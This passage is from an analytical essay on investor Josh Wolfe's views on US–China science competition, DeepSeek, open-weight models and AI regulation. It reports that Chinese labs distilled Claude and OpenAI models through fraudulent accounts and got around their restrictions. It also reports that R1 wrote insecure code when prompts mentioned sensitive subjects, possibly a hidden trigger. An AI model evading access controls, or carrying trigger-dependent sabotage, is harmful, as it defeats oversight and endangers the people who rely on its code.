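People who disagree about China still share some of Wolfe's programme. Wagner and Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, reject blanket condemnation of joint research with China. They want clear guidance on what is dangerous, an approach they call "smart openness". The much more hawkish FDD (2025) also wants stable research funding and foreign talent, but with stronger protection for research results. Wolfe is close to FDD on this, though he has said much less about protecting results.

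Robert Atkinson, the president of ITIF, poses a harder challenge. In *Testimony to the US Senate Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*, Atkinson (2026) rejected the old belief that China could not innovate. He asked senators for more research money, but wanted more of it to go to applied research and to industries that matter for national power. His argument has merit if discoveries cross borders more easily than factories do, though breakthroughs remain as hard to predict as Wolfe says.

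### Research budgets and technology counts

When ChinaTalk asked in June 2025 what the economy gets from basic research, Wolfe answered, "Long-term: everything." He said the value is hard to see in the short term, which makes research an easy target. He also claimed that Washington had cut science funding in 20 of the past 22 years, which is wrong if he meant dollars. According to MIT's *America's Coming Brain Drain*, federal spending on research and development has risen in real terms in recent decades, but its share of the federal budget fell from more than 10 per cent in the mid-1960s to 3 per cent.

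Science funding was disrupted in 2025, however. Wolfe described a neuroscientist who lost grants because a search for the word "trans" had picked up "neurotransmitters". *The Week of July 28, 2025* (2025), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, covers a letter in which National Science Foundation (NSF) employees said the White House was withholding $2.2 billion from the agency. Their union's president said the NSF had lost a third of its staff.

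For 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by more than half and the NIH's by about 40 per cent. Congress refused, giving the NSF about $8.75 billion, roughly 3 per cent less than the year before, and raising the NIH's budget slightly. Most of the damage so far has therefore come from lost grants, lost staff and delays.

Wolfe's warnings often include a count of technologies in which China leads. TBPN Digest reports that he put it at nearly 40 of 44 in May 2025, and he told Barron's it was "40 of the top 44" after first saying "I don't know". Both figures are versions of a count by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). Gorman had cited that count at the hearing as 37, the same figure reported in the South China Morning Post's *China leads US in global competition for key emerging technologies, study finds*.

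That count was out of date by the time Wolfe spoke. ASPI's *US cuts to science and technology could fast-track China's tech dominance* (2025) gave China the lead in 57 of 64 technologies, and the institute's 2026 update raised that to 69 of 74. Wolfe had the number wrong, but the proportion it implies, 91 per cent, is close to the 93 per cent in the 2026 update. The original count was 84 per cent.

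The bigger problem is that the count is based on highly cited papers, and ASPI cautions that it does not measure a country's current level of technology. In the latest update, China overtook the United States in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, although American companies still make the strongest chatbots. In early 2025, ASPI thought the main remaining American advantage was in putting technology to use.

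Wolfe can still take the count as a warning because, in his account, industries begin with research. If he is right, today's American products depend partly on older American research, and the American lead in products could shrink later.

### The Lux helpline

On 8 May 2025 Lux Capital offered help to scientists who had lost grants or visas. Its announcement, *Our Helpline for American Scientists*, which the firm signed collectively, commits at least $100 million to new companies based on academic work. It compares American policy to a plan the Politburo might have drafted for "America's self-sabotage".

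Wolfe told ChinaTalk that Lux usually backs research that is about 90 per cent proven, but would now accept work that is half proven. Lux could start a company around a scientist, license the work to a company it already backs, or have that company sponsor the research. One scientist who called was developing materials that resist radiation in space, and Lux had 17 space companies that might pay for the work.

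Wolfe told Barron's that the money came "out of capital interest, not philanthropy". That fits his theory, because Lux is still looking for something to sell, and the helpline offers little to a scientist with no product in view. Wolfe called the sum "a drop in the bucket", and it is less than a twentieth of what NSF staff said the White House was withholding.

Lux could gain from the cuts at first, since scientists without grants have fewer choices and may accept worse terms from investors. Wolfe still opposes them, which makes him more believable here than on defence spending, though his firm also needs public research to supply future companies.

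Lux Capital's *Lux Q4 2025 Report*, a letter to its investors, says the NIH helped fund over 90 per cent of the drugs approved in the past half century. It then calls for private investment to make up for the retreat in public funding, although by Wolfe's own account investors will not do that for undirected research.

### Sci-tech diplomacy

Ten days before the helpline opened, Wolfe and Brett McGurk published Lux Capital's *The Case for Sci-Tech Diplomacy*. McGurk had coordinated Middle East policy in the Biden White House before joining Lux as a venture partner. They argued that cuts to the NIH and NSF would save little money and might hand scientific leadership to Beijing. They also asked whether the United States should wall off its technology or develop it with partners, and how it could win the "talent war". They said they did not pretend to have the answers, but they plainly leaned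 towards partners and open recruitment.

They wrote that America's share of international students had fallen from 23 per cent in 2000 to 15 per cent. This is a share of all students worldwide who study abroad, and it fell even though the number in America roughly doubled, because other countries attracted more. Wolfe misstated the figure on ChinaTalk weeks later, saying that foreigners had gone from about 25 per cent of the American student body to between 12 and 15 per cent, when the true share is about 6 per cent.

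In practice, sci-tech diplomacy means finding a foreign partner for an American breakthrough. Wolfe's example for Barron's was eGenesis, a Lux company that modifies pigs so their kidneys can be transplanted into people. Hospitals in the United Arab Emirates have skilled transplant surgeons but few donors, so Lux saw a partner there. Lux Capital's *Lux Q1 2025 Report* (2025) describes a wider network from India through the Gulf and Israel to Europe, as a counter to China's Belt and Road.

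The policy is also a way for Lux to find customers and investors. Lux Capital's *Meet the people behind lux* lists an August 2025 interview with McGurk headlined "The former Mideast diplomat bringing Gulf cash to Silicon Valley". The Gulf states also do business with China, and McGurk and Wolfe acknowledged that Washington was divided over how far to trust such partners. Each new partner expands the market for American science but is also another place where China can seek it. The choice between controls and partnerships is therefore less clear than their essay suggests, because controls on China work only if the partners help enforce them.

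## Chinese open models and AI regulation at home

In January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time. R1 was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* gives the reported training cost as roughly $6 million. That was a small fraction of what American laboratories were spending, though it excluded the cost of earlier experiments.

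Wolfe responded on Bloomberg Television on 31 January, calling DeepSeek a "grave national security threat" and a "wake up call" for America, according to Bloomberg's *Venture Capitalist Wolfe Calls for More Investment to Combat DeepSeek ‘Threat’* (2025). He grouped it with the drone maker DJI and ByteDance's video app TikTok as technologies that the Chinese government had used, or could use, for military purposes. He said they were "not companies" but "arms of the government", designed to erode American competitiveness. In response, he called for more money for young scientists and an immigration policy that attracts and keeps talent, both of which he had been urging since 2023.

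"Could use" is a weak claim, because any government could put a good drone or language model to military use. Just Security cites stronger evidence from the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank that documented dozens of Chinese army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. The contracts prove little about the company, since the army can download an open model without asking. Just Security also quotes American officials who said that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to military and intelligence operations. If true, that would be much closer to what Wolfe said, but outsiders can't check it.

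DeepSeek also fits badly with Wolfe's 2023 claim that China's state-directed system is inferior. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* describes a company that began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund used AI for trading. Liang had been collecting Nvidia chips since 2021. He shared some of Wolfe's doubts about Chinese business culture, though DeepSeek itself weakens them. He thought Chinese companies were used to following others and lacked confidence and good management of talent more than capital.

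If DeepSeek is an arm of the government, the system Wolfe considers inferior produced a model good enough to alarm him. But "arms of the government" is too strong if DeepSeek is a hedge-fund manager's private venture. Wolfe could resolve this problem by arguing that DeepSeek copied American models, and there is now a good deal of evidence about whether it did.

### Data, censorship and market share

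Wolfe's charge mixes at least three different risks. Chinese authorities might obtain data from people who use DeepSeek's app, the model might give censored or sabotaged answers, and Chinese models might take customers from American ones.

The evidence is strongest for the risk to data. DeepSeek's privacy policy says it sends users' data to China, where the law can oblige companies to hand it over. Researchers at Feroot Security also found code in the web login page that connects to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, although nobody has confirmed how much data passed that way. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea among the governments that acted against the app, and says NASA and the US Navy told staff not to use it. People who download the model and run it on their own computers avoid this risk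 because their questions never reach the company.

Downloading the model removes only part of its censorship. Early tests found that DeepSeek's chatbot changed or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85 per cent of cases. Some of that came from a filter in the app, which a downloaded copy doesn't have, but DeepSeek had trained the rest into the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use these to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

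A company that uses a model to sort invoices may not care about its answers on Tiananmen Square. Sabotage would matter much more, but the evidence for it is thin. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training than deliberate sabotage. But sabotage is hard to rule out, because nobody can yet read a model's parameters well enough to be sure that nothing is hidden in them.

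Market share probably matters most to Wolfe, who told Barron's that the contest worth winning was over whose AI models the world uses. *Are open models catching up*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that R1 saw little economic use, but that newer Chinese models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks as the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model scored three points below the best closed one on a widely used index, at 60 per cent of the price. These findings are good reasons to expect customers to switch to open models, but they don't show how many have.

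Wolfe's remedies address only the loss of market share, and they would work slowly. A larger research budget would not stop an official from typing secrets into a Chinese app, but restricting the app would. Testing a downloaded model before use would catch some of the censorship and faulty code.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The new model gains some of the stronger one's abilities at much lower cost. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese companies doing it covertly with American models, against the owners' terms of use.

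In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000, less than 1 per cent. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had found ways around its restrictions.

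Later figures were much larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July 2026 to DeepSeek, and 151 million between May and July to Alibaba. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that at the end of September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

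American security agencies went further than the companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six firms and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies said the firms had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is still a milder accusation than Wolfe's, because being aware of the campaigns does not mean the government ordered them. China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound".

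Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse of distillation, and Anthropic cites its findings in support of chip export controls, which it already favoured. But Chinese documents also support their accusations. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 academic papers, patents, job notices and other records, and describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. It is much less clear how far distillation explains Chinese progress. Just Security, which calls for sanctions against the companies, acknowledges that the gain from any one distillation campaign is hard to measure from outside.

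This evidence partly supports Wolfe's 2023 view, because it suggests that some Chinese progress depends on American work. But it doesn't show that the companies are arms of the government. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder forbade researchers to distil rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance is not among the six firms that the American agencies named, but it owns TikTok, which Wolfe put in the same category as DeepSeek. If both companies were carrying out one government plan to catch up, they would probably not have made opposite choices about such a useful shortcut.

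### Where Chinese open models stand

By late 2026 a Chinese model led the open-weight field. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each open model and the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index that tracks progress over time. On 3 December the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

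Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. R1, the model that alarmed Wolfe, was 130 days behind at its release. The lag varies a lot from one release to the next, so this difference is weak evidence of rapid catching up. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open model from 2024, was only 71 days behind.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average for open models since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen, so the private results are probably the better guide to how these models handle unfamiliar work. All the estimates leave out models that American companies have built but not released.

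American companies offer the best models for rent, but a customer who wants to run a model on its own machines will find the best ones in China. Many governments and companies have reasons to prefer running their own, including the wish for independence that Wolfe calls technological sovereignty. More research money would do little to reduce China's lead in open models, because American companies already have stronger models but mostly choose not to publish them.

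### The Hugging Face stake

Wolfe's firm, Lux, part-owns Hugging Face, which distributes the model he called a grave threat. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of important open models with download links, and the links for DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 all lead to Hugging Face. Bloomberg mentioned Lux's holding in its article on the interview, but the article includes no comment from Wolfe about the conflict of interest.

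Wolfe could defend the investment in Hugging Face on the grounds that it distributes Chinese models people can run without sending data to China, lets researchers look for faults in them, and also carries American models. This defense works well against the worry about data, but not the one about market share, because easy downloads help Chinese developers win users abroad.

Wolfe did not ask for a ban on Chinese model weights in the interview. A ban would probably reduce Hugging Face's traffic, but nothing suggests that the stake in the company was his reason for not asking, since he has recommended research funding and immigration for almost every problem with China. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

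### What Wolfe has said about regulation

Wolfe's clearest remarks on regulation come from his 2023 testimony to the House Select Committee on the CCP, and they are not about AI. He said that ethics rules and regulators can slow American biotechnology, then asked the committee to imagine that a cure for Alzheimer's disease appears within a few years and that everybody wants it for their mother. "But what if we found out that that was tested on a million Uyghurs?" he asked.

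He did not say whether people should refuse the cure. He recalled the words "never again" from his Jewish upbringing, said that nobody should be indifferent to the abuses in China, and called for more competitive American science, public money to fund it, and freedom for private companies to sell the results. He did not ask Congress to relax any ethical rule. That would have weakened his example, because an American cure is better in his story only if the Americans tested it ethically. He treats the rules as a disadvantage, but one the country should make up for in other ways.

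His other remark was about finance. Barr asked whether laws or regulations were holding back private investment in advanced technology, and Wolfe said he believed they were, though unintentionally. His example was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened company accounting rules in 2002 after the Enron scandal. He argued that rules written to prevent the last crisis, which is unlikely to recur, "end up slowing down the next wave".

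This argument is hard to apply to AI. Laws on advanced AI mostly address disasters that have not happened yet, so lawmakers can't be accused of preparing for the last one. They may be wrong about the next one, but Wolfe did not make that criticism. He also did not blame regulation when LaHood asked how far the country's problems came from getting in its own way "through regulations and politics". Wolfe said that it depended in part on the sector, then turned to competition and suppliers.

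These remarks don't show that Wolfe opposes any particular AI law, a pause in development or warnings of catastrophe, though one could reasonably guess from his views that he dislikes heavy regulation of AI. His remedies for DeepSeek did not include loosening AI rules. His partner Shahin Farshchi testified on AI to the House Science Committee in June 2023, but that is evidence of Farshchi's views.

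### The race argument

Others cite the race with China as a reason not to regulate AI. They usually argue that rules would slow American laboratories, that the American lead is too small to survive the delay, and that China would not hold itself back in return. Wolfe's comment on biotechnology resembles the first claim, and his alarm over DeepSeek would support the second, but he did not combine them into this argument at the hearing.

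So far, most American AI rules are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

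These duties cost money, but probably not enough to affect the race. In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the safety rules then under discussion would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model, while the United States had roughly ten times China's computing power. A loss of 1 per cent would cut that tenfold advantage to 9.9. The effect is also small using a Federal Reserve analysis, cited by Just Security, that gave the United States 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 per cent. Taking 1 per cent off the American side lowers that ratio from about 5.3 to about 5.2.

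Someone who believes in the race could fairly answer that delay matters more than money. If the lead is three or four months, a rule that held back every new model for six months would erase it, even if the rule cost little. This is a serious objection to a long pause or a slow licensing system that binds only American companies, but a weak one to requiring companies to publish a safety plan.

Measuring the lead in months also leaves out how much Chinese progress may depend on American models. If the security agencies are right that Chinese companies depend on distillation, slower progress in America would leave them with less to copy. They could catch up, but to go ahead they would have to make more of the discoveries themselves, with much less computing power. People who say that China mainly copies, and also that it would race past a cautious America, need to explain how it would move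 from copying to leading. DeepSeek's own engineering suggests that it might, so China's possible dependence on distillation weakens the race argument but doesn't refute it.

Some rules could even extend America's lead over China. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent. A law requiring every large American developer to take similar precautions would burden them, but it would also slow their Chinese rivals.

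Evanina told the committee it was "naive" to expect any agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and that the party would never accept an American proposal on AI. That was too sweeping, since Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is a small exception, because the agreement was easy to make and would be hard to verify.

China also restricts its own AI companies. Gorman said that Chinese chatbots must obey strict censorship and promote "core socialist values", and that developers can't use much of the world's text because it mentions the Communist Party. Beijing has evidently accepted somewhat slower progress to keep control of the technology. It might accept even slower progress if it feared losing control of the models themselves, though censorship is poor evidence that it would act to protect anyone else.

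The race argument also holds only if staying ahead would keep the United States safe. Gimenez told the hearing that permanent American dominance was the only way to limit military uses of AI, because he did not trust the party to keep any agreement. Gorman agreed that competing should come first, but she doubted that the country could keep a lead large enough to fully deter Chinese autonomous weapons. She wanted the United States to lead a coalition in setting rules for autonomous weapons.

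The best reply to Gorman is that a lead can be worth having even if it deters nobody. A country that is well ahead can hold back a dangerous model for more testing without losing its lead, and other governments are more likely to copy the rules of the country that makes the best models. But this is a reason to build a lead and then give up some of it for caution. People who oppose every safety rule because it might cause a few weeks' delay would never get that benefit.
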